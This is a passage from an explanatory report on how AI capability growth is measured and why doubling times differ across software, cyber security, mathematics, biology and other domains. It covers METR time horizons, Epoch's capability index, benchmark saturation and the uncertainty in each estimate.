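# Why AI capability grows at different rates in different domains, and what that means for forecasting

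## How growth in AI ability is measured

Researchers test large language models, the artificial intelligence (AI) systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, in software engineering, cyber security, mathematics, biology and many other fields, and find that the models improve faster in some fields than in others. To predict when AI will be able to do a particular job, a forecaster can extrapolate from progress in that kind of work alone or from progress in AI as a whole. Both methods require a scale for measuring ability, and the choice of scale accounts for part of the apparent gap between fields.

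A domain is a kind of work with its own tests, such as software engineering or biology. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so researchers can use it to compare models. For example, SWE-bench Verified consists of real bugs from open-source software projects, each with an automatic check of whether the model's fix works. The score is usually the percentage of tasks the model got right. A frontier model is one that scored higher than every earlier model when it came out, and growth rates normally describe the trend among frontier models only.

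### Why a percentage has no growth rate

A benchmark score reported as a percentage can't exceed 100%, so its growth has to slow near the top, however fast the models are improving. If the best score doubles from 40% to 80% in a year, it can't double again, and extending the straight line gives 120% for the following year.

Equal gains in a benchmark score don't always represent equal improvements. Going from 50% to 60% eliminates a fifth of a model's errors, while going from 89% to 99% eliminates ten elevenths of them. The size of a gain also depends on which problems the test's designers included. If the same trick solves 60 problems on a 300-problem test, the first model to learn it gains 20 percentage points at once.

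Statisticians deal with the ceiling by converting the percentage to log-odds, the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

log-odds = ln(p / (1 − p))

A 50% score has log-odds of 0, 60% has 0.41, 89% has 2.09 and 99% has 4.60. On this scale, which has no floor or ceiling, the gain from 89% to 99% is about six times as large as the gain from 50% to 60%. But high log-odds can come from either an able model or an easy test, so a model with log-odds of 2 on school arithmetic need not be as able as one with log-odds of 2 on research mathematics.

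### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams, handles that problem. It places test-takers and questions on a single scale with the formula

P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is the slope, which controls how sharply the chance of success rises as ability passes difficulty. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which turns log-odds into a probability, so the log-odds of success are a(θ − b). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is 50%. With a slope of 1, the chance is 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty and 88% when it is two units above.

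To fit the formula, a computer searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that make the table of right and wrong answers most probable. The table doesn't determine where zero lies on the ability scale or how large one unit is.

### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, California, gave the scale a familiar unit. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, did not let the computer infer each task's difficulty from the models' results. They used the time a skilled human needs for the task. In the formula above, put log₂t in place of the difficulty b, put log₂h in place of the ability θ, and write β for the slope:

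P(success) = σ(β(log₂h − log₂t))

In the formula, t is the time a human takes to do the task, and h is a value specific to each model. When t equals h, the bracket is zero and the model has a 50% chance of success, so METR calls h the model's 50% time horizon. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one-hour to two-hour tasks counts as much as going from ten-minute to twenty-minute tasks.

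Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The shortest take a person about a second; others, such as rewriting a trading simulator to run many times faster on a graphics chip, take a working day. Professionals with about five years' experience were timed on most of the tasks, and the geometric mean of the successful times on each task became its t. Each AI model tried each task about eight times, and the researchers used logistic regression to find the h and β that best fit its successes and failures. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of 2 seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. These horizons refer to the time people need for the tasks, not the time the model spends working, which is usually much shorter.

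A 50% chance of success is a low standard for most work, so METR also reports an 80% horizon, which follows from the same curve. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives an average slope of roughly 0.6 on the original task suite, which means that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by e^0.6, or about 1.8. The odds of success are one to one at the 50% horizon and four to one at the 80% horizon. Moving from the first to the second takes ln 4 / 0.6, or about 2.31, halvings of task length, which makes the task 2^2.31, or about 5, times shorter. A model with a 50% horizon of five hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about one hour. Kwa and colleagues measured 80% horizons 4 to 6 times shorter than the 50% ones.

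By the same calculation, the 99% horizon is about 1/200 of h, but the data cannot support this estimate. METR (2026), in a note on the method's limits, estimates that measuring the 99% horizon would take around 300 highly diverse tasks in every band of task length.

### Doubling time

If a horizon grows by a constant factor each month, it has a constant doubling time D, measured in months, and grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) per year. A horizon that goes from 30 minutes to 4 hours in a year has grown eightfold, which is three doublings, so D is 4 months. Halving the doubling time squares the yearly factor, so a D of 2 months would give a factor of 64. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of 207 days for 2019 to early 2025, which corresponds to a factor of about 3.4 a year.

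The choice of success rate makes little difference to the doubling time. If β stays the same from model to model, the 80% horizon is always the same fraction of the 50% horizon, so both double at the same rate. Kwa and colleagues found doubling times of 204 days for the 80% horizon and 207 days for the 50% horizon.

The horizons themselves are much less certain than their rate of growth. METR's estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation, and the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. But a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Multiplying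 every human time by 2.3 adds the same 1.2 to every log₂h, which raises the trend line without changing its slope. The slope could change if stronger professionals took on the harder tasks, because the recorded times for those tasks would then be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler had no data to test for that.

METR is also running out of long tasks. In its running record, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current task suite. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

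### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Human times are expensive to collect, and many benchmarks have none. The research institute Epoch AI measures capability without them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) applies the item response formula to whole benchmarks instead of single questions, so a model's expected score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty (not the doubling time) and α is the benchmark's slope. It fits the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The public version, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), uses 41 benchmarks according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, which also points to separate indices for software engineering and mathematics.

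Models tested on more than one benchmark let Epoch place different benchmarks on the same scale. Suppose a model scores 90% on an old test and 10% on a new one, and both tests have a slope of 1. Its log-odds are +2.2 on the old test and −2.2 on the new one, so the new test is 4.4 units harder. A later model that was never run on the old test scores 50% on the new one. Its capability equals the new test's difficulty, which puts it 2.2 units above the first model. With enough overlaps, Epoch can compare models that share no benchmark.

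The zero and the unit remain arbitrary. Adding the same constant to every capability and difficulty leaves the predicted scores unchanged, because the formula uses only the difference C − D. Halving all the capabilities and difficulties while doubling the slopes also leaves the scores unchanged. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025. This does not mean GPT-5 is 15% more capable, since Epoch could have assigned them 0 and 20 instead, which would keep the 20-point gap but leave the ratio undefined. Only differences between ECI values carry meaning. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, 5 points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index launched.

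The slopes matter when comparing growth across benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares WeirdML, a collection of unusual machine-learning problems, with ARC-AGI, a collection of visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4 on the ECI scale, but a line of models has to gain about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. If capability rose by a steady 13 points a year, scores would rise from 20% to 80% in one year on ARC-AGI and in nearly three on WeirdML, even though the underlying growth was the same.

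### The case against any yardstick

Comparing growth rates across domains, such as saying that ability grows twice as fast in one as in another, requires a scale whose steps are equal at every level and in both domains. Kilograms have this property, but there is a serious argument that no measure of AI ability does.

The apparently equal steps on an item response theory scale depend on the assumed logistic curve. Another S-shaped curve could fit the scores about as well but put different distances between the same models. If each benchmark can have its own curve, the scores determine little more than the order of the models. Benchmarks also change as models improve, because designers aim new ones at tasks that current models can almost do. If newer benchmarks separate models more finely, they could make slowing progress look steady. Ruling this out from the fit requires assuming that all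 benchmarks share one shape of curve.

The effect of the choice of curve on time horizons is partly known. In a note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates of Claude Opus 4.6, and the 50% horizon varied by a factor of about 1.5 among the reasonable ones. That variation is small compared with the trend in time horizons, which spans several orders of magnitude.

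A deeper problem is how to interpret the time horizon. Hours look like a natural unit with a true zero, but measuring progress in hours gives a result few people would accept. METR put Opus 4.5 at just under 5 hours and its successor, Opus 4.6, at about 12. That gain of about 7 hours is larger than all earlier progress combined, yet it is only 1.3 doublings, compared with 13 between GPT-2 and Opus 4.5. The measurements do not rule out the description in hours. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line relating their capability index to the logarithm of the time horizon accounts for 85% of the variation, so the index's steady rise and the horizon's exponential rise are largely the same trend in different units.

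An invented case shows how far the choice can go. Two domains each have a year of progress:

| | Domain A | Domain B |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon, start to end of year | 1 minute to 16 minutes | 4 hours to 16 hours |
| Human time added | 15 minutes | 12 hours |
| Doublings | 4 | 2 |
| Slope β | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Rise in log-odds on any one task | 1.2 | 2.4 |

A grew twice as fast as B when measured in doublings, but B grew twice as fast as A in log-odds and 48 times as fast in hours. The date on which a model first passed a given mark on a given test does not depend on the unit used.

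### Human time as a common unit

Unlike log-odds and index points, time horizons measure ability in hours of human work, a unit that is the same length in every domain and that employers pay for. Four doublings in one domain can therefore be compared with two in another, at least in terms of working time. METR used time horizons to plot nine existing benchmarks, from contest mathematics to operating a computer by mouse and keyboard, on one chart in minutes. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

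Even within software, extra human time does not add difficulty for AI evenly. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) refitted METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models and estimated the shape of the relation between human time and difficulty for AI from the data. The relation is close to a straight line over most of the range, but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend.

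In some domains, the relation between task length and success almost disappears. METR looked at tests in which a model answers questions about a video, using the video's length as a proxy for human time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos under two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. At that rate of decline, its 50% horizon would be more than 1,000 minutes. People don't need to watch the whole video either, since they can skip through it. METR left such benchmarks out of its main comparison because it considers a time horizon to mean little when β, which measures how steeply success falls with task length, is below 0.25 for more than half the models.

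Other benchmarks publish only an overall score, which isn't enough to estimate both the horizon h and the slope β. For these, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the value from its software suite. When it tested this assumption on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark with a much steeper slope, it overstated how fast the horizon grew. Growth rates for domains without detailed scores therefore depend partly on a slope measured on software tasks.

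The measured growth rate may also depend on whose completion times are used to define task length. METR's software times come mostly from timing contractors, while its times for the AIME, a school mathematics contest, come from an estimate of how candidates should divide up three hours. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own programming jobs to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. An error of that size does not change the growth rate if it is the same for short and long tasks, but it may not be. On SWE-bench Verified, where the times are estimates for an engineer who knows the code, Kwa and colleagues found a doubling time of around 70 days, against 143 days on their own suite for models of the same period. They suspect that the estimates understate how long contractors would need, especially for the easier tasks.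 That would widen the measured gap between easy and hard tasks, so the same improvement in the models would count as more doublings. If they are right, the choice of whose times to use can halve the doubling time within a single domain.

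## Measured rates in software, cyber, mathematics, biology and other domains

Software has the longest record of growth in AI ability, and most attempts to measure other domains copy METR's method for software. The published rates cover different periods, success levels and kinds of task, which explains some of the differences between them.

### Software

METR draws its tasks from software engineering, machine learning and cyber security, so its software series includes some work that other groups measure separately as cyber. The tasks are self-contained, and a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. The contractors who supplied most of the human times generally had the same instructions and tools as the models, and knew little about each problem beforehand. A two-hour horizon therefore means two hours of work for a new hire or a freelancer.

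Between 2019 and 2025 the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months, with faster growth towards the end. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) puts the doubling time at around 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 up to August. These are equivalent to yearly growth of 3.3-fold, 3.9-fold and 6.5-fold.

In January 2026, METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, with more long tasks. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, puts growth since 2024 on the new suite at tenfold a year, or a doubling every 3.6 months. In its original report, METR had suggested a doubling time of three to five months for that period, but based on only six data points.

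Some of the speed-up could come from the change of tasks. METR says its trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks, and it did not re-estimate the models from before 2023, so the seven-month and 3.6-month figures come from partly different tests. But ryan_greenblatt had already found faster growth on the old suite five months before METR replaced it.

The choice of success level doesn't explain the speed-up either. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, fitted its own trend to METR's results at 80% success. The doubling time was 4.2 months for models from OpenAI's o1-preview (late 2024) onward, or 4 months with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview included.

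Another possible artefact is the stretch between 2 and 30 minutes, where, as Nguyen and Fithian found, longer tasks are hardly more difficult for AI. A model that crosses that stretch picks up almost four doublings cheaply, which could have inflated growth in the years when the best horizons were a few minutes long. It can't account for the recent pace. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 had one of about 12 hours in February 2026. That is 2.7 doublings in ten months, or one every 3.7 months, and all of it happened above 30 minutes. (METR measured the two models on different versions of its suite, so the figure is approximate.)

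Estimates of individual models' time horizons are too uncertain to calculate a growth rate from two successive models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, a range of 3.6 doublings, or more than a year of growth at the current pace. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5, and its central estimate was about 2.5 times as high, which would imply a doubling every eight weeks. But the bottom of its interval is barely above the five hours estimated for Opus 4.5, which would imply almost no growth. This uncertainty is largely due to a shortage of long tasks and of human completion times for them. METR has timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and uses estimates for the other 26.

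A horizon also averages over very uneven results. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. METR found that the model succeeded every time on around a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Many two-hour jobs are therefore near-certain successes or near-certain failures rather than even chances, and an employer can't tell which from the horizon alone.

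Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest time horizon update on 20 November 2026. It adds more open-ended tasks and some that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, though models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding.

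Time horizons based on AI companies' internal data are much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares data that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own work with METR-style horizons inferred from ECI scores. At 80% success, the inferred horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's for matching models. Naam also reconstructed a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September 2026, which is 133 times OpenAI's central internal estimate of about 12 minutes.

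The gap in level is believable, because real work is messier than a benchmark and horizons differ by large factors even between benchmarks. Naam also claims that between June and October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the benchmark trend predicts. This claim matters more for growth rates, but the evidence for it is weaker. A series that doubles every four months would double only once in that time, and one side of the comparison is inferred from a general index. If the slower growth continues for another year, though, METR's rate will have been a poor guide to software work inside companies.

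### Cyber security

In AISI's suite of cyber tasks, a model must find and exploit weaknesses in a target system. Some tasks involve reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code), and others involve attacking websites. The longest would take an expert 12 hours. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. Each model can use up to 2.5 million tokens (fragments of words) per task. With that limit, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes.

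In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months, at either 50% or 80% success. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, at 80% success, which raises yearly growth from 2.8-fold to 5.9-fold. Because the fit used few models, AISI repeated it with each one left out in turn. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so one unusual release can't have caused the revision.

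Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then far exceeded both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether this is an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and its tasks are too easy to show which. Mythos Preview solved all six tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time, and the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Without the limit, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate a time horizon.

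The jump also appears in AISI's two cyber ranges, which simulate attacks on small, undefended company networks after the attacker has got in. A new version of Mythos Preview completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack, in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 completed it in 3 of 10. The new Mythos Preview also completed "Cooling Tower", which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. Two ranges are too few to calculate a horizon, but they show that a model can improve noticeably between versions with the same name, which makes it harder to say when a capability arrived.

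The safety research firm Lyptus Research measured AI time horizons on offensive cyber tasks. At 50% success, the horizon has doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. The horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, an OpenAI coding model. Lyptus used 291 tasks, and ten security professionals helped calibrate the estimates of how long the tasks take humans. 4o4 AI's *Import AI 452* lists seven benchmarks in the study, ranging from writing one-line commands to exploiting known flaws in real software, and notes that the two newest leading models were above both trend lines.

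Lyptus gave models 2 million tokens per task. Raising GPT-5.3 Codex's budget to 10 million increased its time horizon from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. That is 1.8 doublings, or about ten months of progress at the recent rate Lyptus measured. The Decoder reports that the researchers suspect they are underestimating the rate of progress as well. A fixed budget would have that effect if newer models made better use of extra tokens than older ones, because a larger budget would then steepen the trend. In AISI's cyber ranges, recent models did gain disproportionately from higher token limits.

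In an earlier, rough research note, *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, Peters (2025) applied METR's method to five benchmarks with tasks ranging from half a second to 25 hours. Peters estimated a doubling time of about 5 months and a 50% horizon of 6 minutes for the best models. Each model was tested in a single shot, as Peters (2025) later pointed out in *Extending cyber task horizons*.

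These series should not be joined end to end, because their tasks, human times and conditions for the models all differed. Going from Peters's 6 minutes in mid-2025 to Lyptus's three hours in early 2026 would take about five doublings in roughly eight months, a pace that neither study found in its own data.

AISI's and Lyptus's results are closer than their headline numbers appear. If the 80% horizon in cyber is about a fifth of the 50% horizon, as it is in software, then AISI's 80% horizon of 16 minutes for Sonnet 4.5 corresponds to a 50% horizon of about 80 minutes. At AISI's rate of one doubling every 4.7 months, that would have grown to about two and a half hours by the time Opus 4.6 came out, just over four months later. Lyptus measured about three hours for Opus 4.6. The comparison is rough because it applies a ratio from software to cyber and uses results from two different sets of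 tasks.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

In July 2025 METR extended the method to other domains using nine existing benchmarks, with almost no new experiments. For each benchmark it needed to know how long the tasks take humans and needed published scores for a range of models. The times and scores were both often rough.

When METR had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it fitted the horizon and the slope together. When it had only a benchmark's published overall percentage, it fixed the slope at 0.6 and searched for the horizon that would produce that percentage.

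For example, suppose a third of a test's tasks take people 10 minutes, a third take 40 and a third take 160. A model with a 40-minute horizon should succeed on 77%, 50% and 23% of the tasks in the three groups, which averages 50%. A model with a 160-minute horizon should succeed on 92%, 77% and 50%, which averages 73%. So if the best score rises from 50% to 73%, the estimated horizon doubles twice. If the true slope were 1.2, the same rise would amount to only about 1.5 doublings, so the method would overstate the growth.

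For multiple-choice tests, METR allowed for lucky guesses. It based each trend on frontier models only, and generally measured how long the trend took to climb from near the benchmark's shortest task to near its longest, to exclude growth outside the tested range. As a check, it applied the cruder method to its own software tasks, and the resulting horizons were usually within 25% of the originals and always within a factor of two.

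METR found time horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes or more in contest mathematics, science questions and programming, and these horizons doubled every 2 to 6 months. METR's own software suite was in the middle, with a horizon of around 100 minutes that doubled about every 4 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any of the domains.

Doubling times of 2 to 6 months correspond to 64-fold to 4-fold growth in a year, but much of this spread may come from the estimates of how long humans take. Mock AIME, a set of practice papers for the AIME, had one of the fastest rates, with a doubling time of about 3 months. METR assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, so the times for 15 questions that fill 180 minutes range from about 5 to 24 minutes. It then adjusted the times for how often a strong candidate gets each question right, from 98% for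 the first to 10% for the last.

If that adjustment means dividing by the success rate, as it did for METR's computer-use times, the last question counts as about four hours. The ratio between the longest and shortest questions then rises from 5 to about 50, or from 2.3 doublings to 5.6, so the same improvement in scores counts as more than twice as many doublings. Without the adjustment, the doubling time would be nearer seven months than three. Adjusting is reasonable because a question that most strong candidates fail is harder than its share of the exam time suggests. But since the 3-month figure depends on the adjustment, it doesn't show that AI improves faster at mathematics than at software.

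Computer use is the clearest example of a domain that lags behind others without improving more slowly. METR found that its time horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than those in software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate. That gap is 5.3 to 6.6 doublings, or about two years at one doubling every four months. Inaccurate mouse clicks may be part of the reason. In OSWorld, where models work from images of the screen, they caused 75% of the failures that its creators examined. But models did about as badly on WebArena, which gives them the underlying structure of a web page. METR regards its OSWorld estimate as especially uncertain because it had only overall scores.

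Tesla's driver-assistance system, sold as Full Self-Driving, improved far more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year or one every 20 months. METR used a different method here, since driving already has a suitable measure in the mean time between failures. The growth rate can still go on the same chart. If failures happen at a constant rate, the chance of driving for a time t without one is

P(no failure) = e^(−t/m)

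where m is the mean time between failures. This chance falls to 50% when t is 0.69m. The 50% horizon is therefore a fixed fraction of m, and the two double together. A doubling time five times as long as software's is also too large a difference to put down to the kind of choice that affected the mathematics figure. Self-driving is the best evidence in the comparison that domains really do improve at different rates, although it is one company's product and a very different kind of system from a language model.

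The other eight benchmarks probably make progress look faster and more uniform than it is across all work. METR points out that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train on, and that designers may choose domains where they expect progress soon. The benchmarks barely test the main skills of management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

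### Mathematics

A longer mathematics series uses a different scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) combines results from tests of increasing difficulty: the hardest level of MATH (a collection of competition problems), a mock AIME, and FrontierMath, whose top tier is the hardest. It also includes results from MathArena, which tests models on mathematics competitions. The paper fits an item response model to individual questions and fixes the scale with the same two AI models as the ECI.

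The researchers then compared eight kinds of trend line by how well each predicted later results. The best was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. The same pattern fitted METR's software horizons and the ECI. Several other accelerating curves did about as well on any one series, so Epoch AI does not give an exact rate.

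The index has an arbitrary unit and doesn't include how long tasks take humans, so its slope can't be converted into a doubling time. But the ratio between two slopes on the same index doesn't depend on the unit, so "two to three times as fast" can be compared with the change in software, where the doubling time fell from about 7 to 3.6 months. This evidence suggests that mathematics and software sped up by similar factors at about the same time. A fourth index, based on the unusual machine-learning problems in WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

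In 2026 AI began to settle well-known open problems in mathematics. By July, a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing claim in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The proof was found with Anthropic's model Claude and is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

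These results are far beyond anything in a school contest, but nobody can place them on a time-horizon chart. A time horizon is based on how long a person takes to finish a task, and no person had finished this one. The 167 years since 1859 cover only failed attempts by many people. A horizon also requires a success rate. METR runs each model several times on every task in a fixed set and counts the failures, but an announcement of a solved problem doesn't include a list of the problems the same model failed to solve. Finally, a time horizon measures what a model does alone, and Alpöge guided the approach for part of the way.

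The proofs give firm dates, so anyone who forecast that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis after 2026 predicted too late a date, whatever scale they used. To measure a rate, researchers would need a fixed list of open problems, chosen in advance and graded by difficulty, and a record of every attempt.

### Biology

None of the nine benchmarks in METR's comparison is devoted to biology. The nearest is GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. METR gives a single horizon for all three subjects combined. METR listed ProtocolQA, a test about laboratory procedures, among the benchmarks it might add later.

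The best-known biology tests, such as LAB-Bench (which includes ProtocolQA) and the Virology Capabilities Test, score models by the percentage of questions they get right. These scores can show when a model overtook human experts on the same questions. They can't by themselves provide a doubling time comparable to the 4.7 months for cyber, because scores can't exceed 100% and the questions aren't labeled with how long they take people to answer.

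Timing experts on the questions might not be enough to produce a meaningful time horizon. On GPQA Diamond, METR found that once models' scores approached the maximum, the time humans needed no longer predicted which questions the models would get wrong. If the same happened with virology questions, a horizon would mean little. It would also cover only answering questions about experiments, since none of these tests measures the ability to carry them out.

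### Comparing the rates

In much of this record, doubling times vary more with the period measured than with the domain. Software's doubling time is about 7 months over the long run but about 4 months since 2024. In Lyptus's series, cyber's is 9.8 months over the long run and 5.7 months more recently. Cyber's long-run figure is more than twice software's recent one, mostly because the periods differ.

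Over matching periods, Lyptus's doubling times for cyber are about 1.4 times as long as METR's for software. Even this difference may not be real, because Lyptus held models to a fixed token budget, while METR gave them enough computing power for their results to level off. If newer models gain more from a larger budget, the limit slows measured growth in cyber but not in software. AISI, which also limits tokens, describes its doubling time of 4.7 months for cyber as close to the 4.2 months it calculated for software.

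Small differences in doubling time greatly change a forecast. Over two years, a doubling time of 3.6 months multiplies the horizon by about 100, and one of 4.7 months multiplies it by about 34. Both doubling times are within the range that researchers have reported for closely related work.

| Domain and period | Source | Doubling time | Growth per year | Success level | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
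| Software, 2019–2025 | METR | 7 months | 3.3× | 50% | Averages over a period in which growth sped up |
| Software, since 2024, as of July 2025 | METR | 4 months | 8× | 50% | Few models |
| Software, since 2024, as of January 2026 | *METR time horizons now 10x year* | 3.6 months | 10× | 50% | Most of the longest tasks have estimated human times |
| Software, since late 2024 | AISI, from METR's results | 4.2 months | 7.2× | 80% | Few models; same shortage of timed long tasks |
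| Cyber, estimate of November 2025 | AISI | 8 months | 2.8× | 50% and 80% | Revised within three months |
| Cyber, late 2024 to February 2026 | AISI | 4.7 months | 5.9× | 80% | Later models far exceeded it; only six tasks of eight hours or more |
| Cyber, since 2019 | Lyptus, via The Decoder | 9.8 months | 2.3× | 50% | Newest models are above the trend |
| Cyber, since 2024 | Lyptus, via The Decoder | 5.7 months | 4.3× | 50% | Horizon more than triples with a larger token budget |
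| Cyber, to mid-2025 | Peters | 5 months | 5.3× | 50% | Single-shot tests |
| Mathematics, science questions and code, to 2025 | METR | 2–6 months | 4× to 64× | 50% | Sensitive to estimated human times and assumed slopes |
| Contest mathematics (Mock AIME), to 2025 | METR | 3 months | 16× | 50% | Nobody timed people on the questions |
| Computer use, to 2025 | METR | Similar to software | Similar to software | 50% | Overall scores only for OSWorld |
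| Tesla self-driving, to 2025 | METR | 20 months | 1.5× | Mean time between failures | One product, measured by a different method |

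## How tests distort growth rates

AI can improve at the same speed in two domains and still appear to have very different growth rates. Suppose its ability rises by one log-odds unit every six months in both, but one domain has an easy test and the other has a test four units harder.

| Months | Score on easy test | Score on hard test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 12% | 0.2% |
| 12 | 27% | 0.7% |
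| 18 | 50% | 2% |
| 24 | 73% | 5% |
| 30 | 88% | 12% |
| 36 | 95% | 27% |

In the second year, the easy test's score rises by 46 percentage points and the hard test's by 4. When the easy test's score is about 80%, the hard test's is about 7%. Progress looks finished in one domain and stalled in the other, though the only difference is that scores on the hard test lag by two years.

Converting the scores to log-odds recovers the equal growth only if the tests have enough questions. On a 100-question test, going from one right answer to two adds 0.7 log-odds units, which looks like four months of progress but could easily be luck. Going from 50 to 51 adds 0.04 units, or about a week of progress.

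### Saturation

A test is saturated when its best scores are so near the maximum that it no longer separates models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, found saturation in nearly half of 60 text-based benchmarks. For each one they compared the best score, s₁, with the fifth-best, s₅:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap, roughly the size of gap that chance alone would produce. The index is near 1 when the leading models are too close to tell apart and near 0 when they are clearly different.

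The "nearly half" figure depends on a judgment call. To stop very long tests from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues used the square root of the number of questions, so a 400-question test counts as 20 questions. If its top scores are 95% and 93%, the index is 0.93, in the highest of their five bands. Counting all 400 questions would give 0.24, in the second-lowest band. When they tried full counts, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band, but the ranking hardly changed, so the ranking is more trustworthy than the total. Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, and benchmarks built by experts resisted saturation better. Keeping the questions private made little difference, but only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private.

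The index is also equally high whether the five leading models all score about 1% or all score 99%, so it doesn't show whether they almost entirely fail a test or have nearly solved it. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and point out that such a benchmark can start to distinguish between models again after a technical advance.

Time horizons have no maximum, but measuring them requires tasks that the best models fail. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of METR's 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. So few failures can't rule out a much longer horizon, which is why the 95% interval around its estimate of about 12 hours extends down only to 5.3 hours but up to 66 hours.

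In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even its expanded suite, Time Horizon 1.1, as nearly saturated. It issued its warning about measurements above 16 hours in May, when it added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its running record.

Near saturation, small choices in the analysis also matter more. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its regularization, a statistical penalty that discourages extreme estimates. The correction cut the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or just over a month of progress at the recent pace. That hardly affects a trend over several years, but it is large compared with the gap between two successive models.

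Tests run out of hard tasks first in the domains where AI improves fastest. This has already happened in software and cyber security, so their latest growth rates are the least certain, even though forecasters now most want to know whether progress there is still speeding up.

### Faulty answer keys and leaked problems

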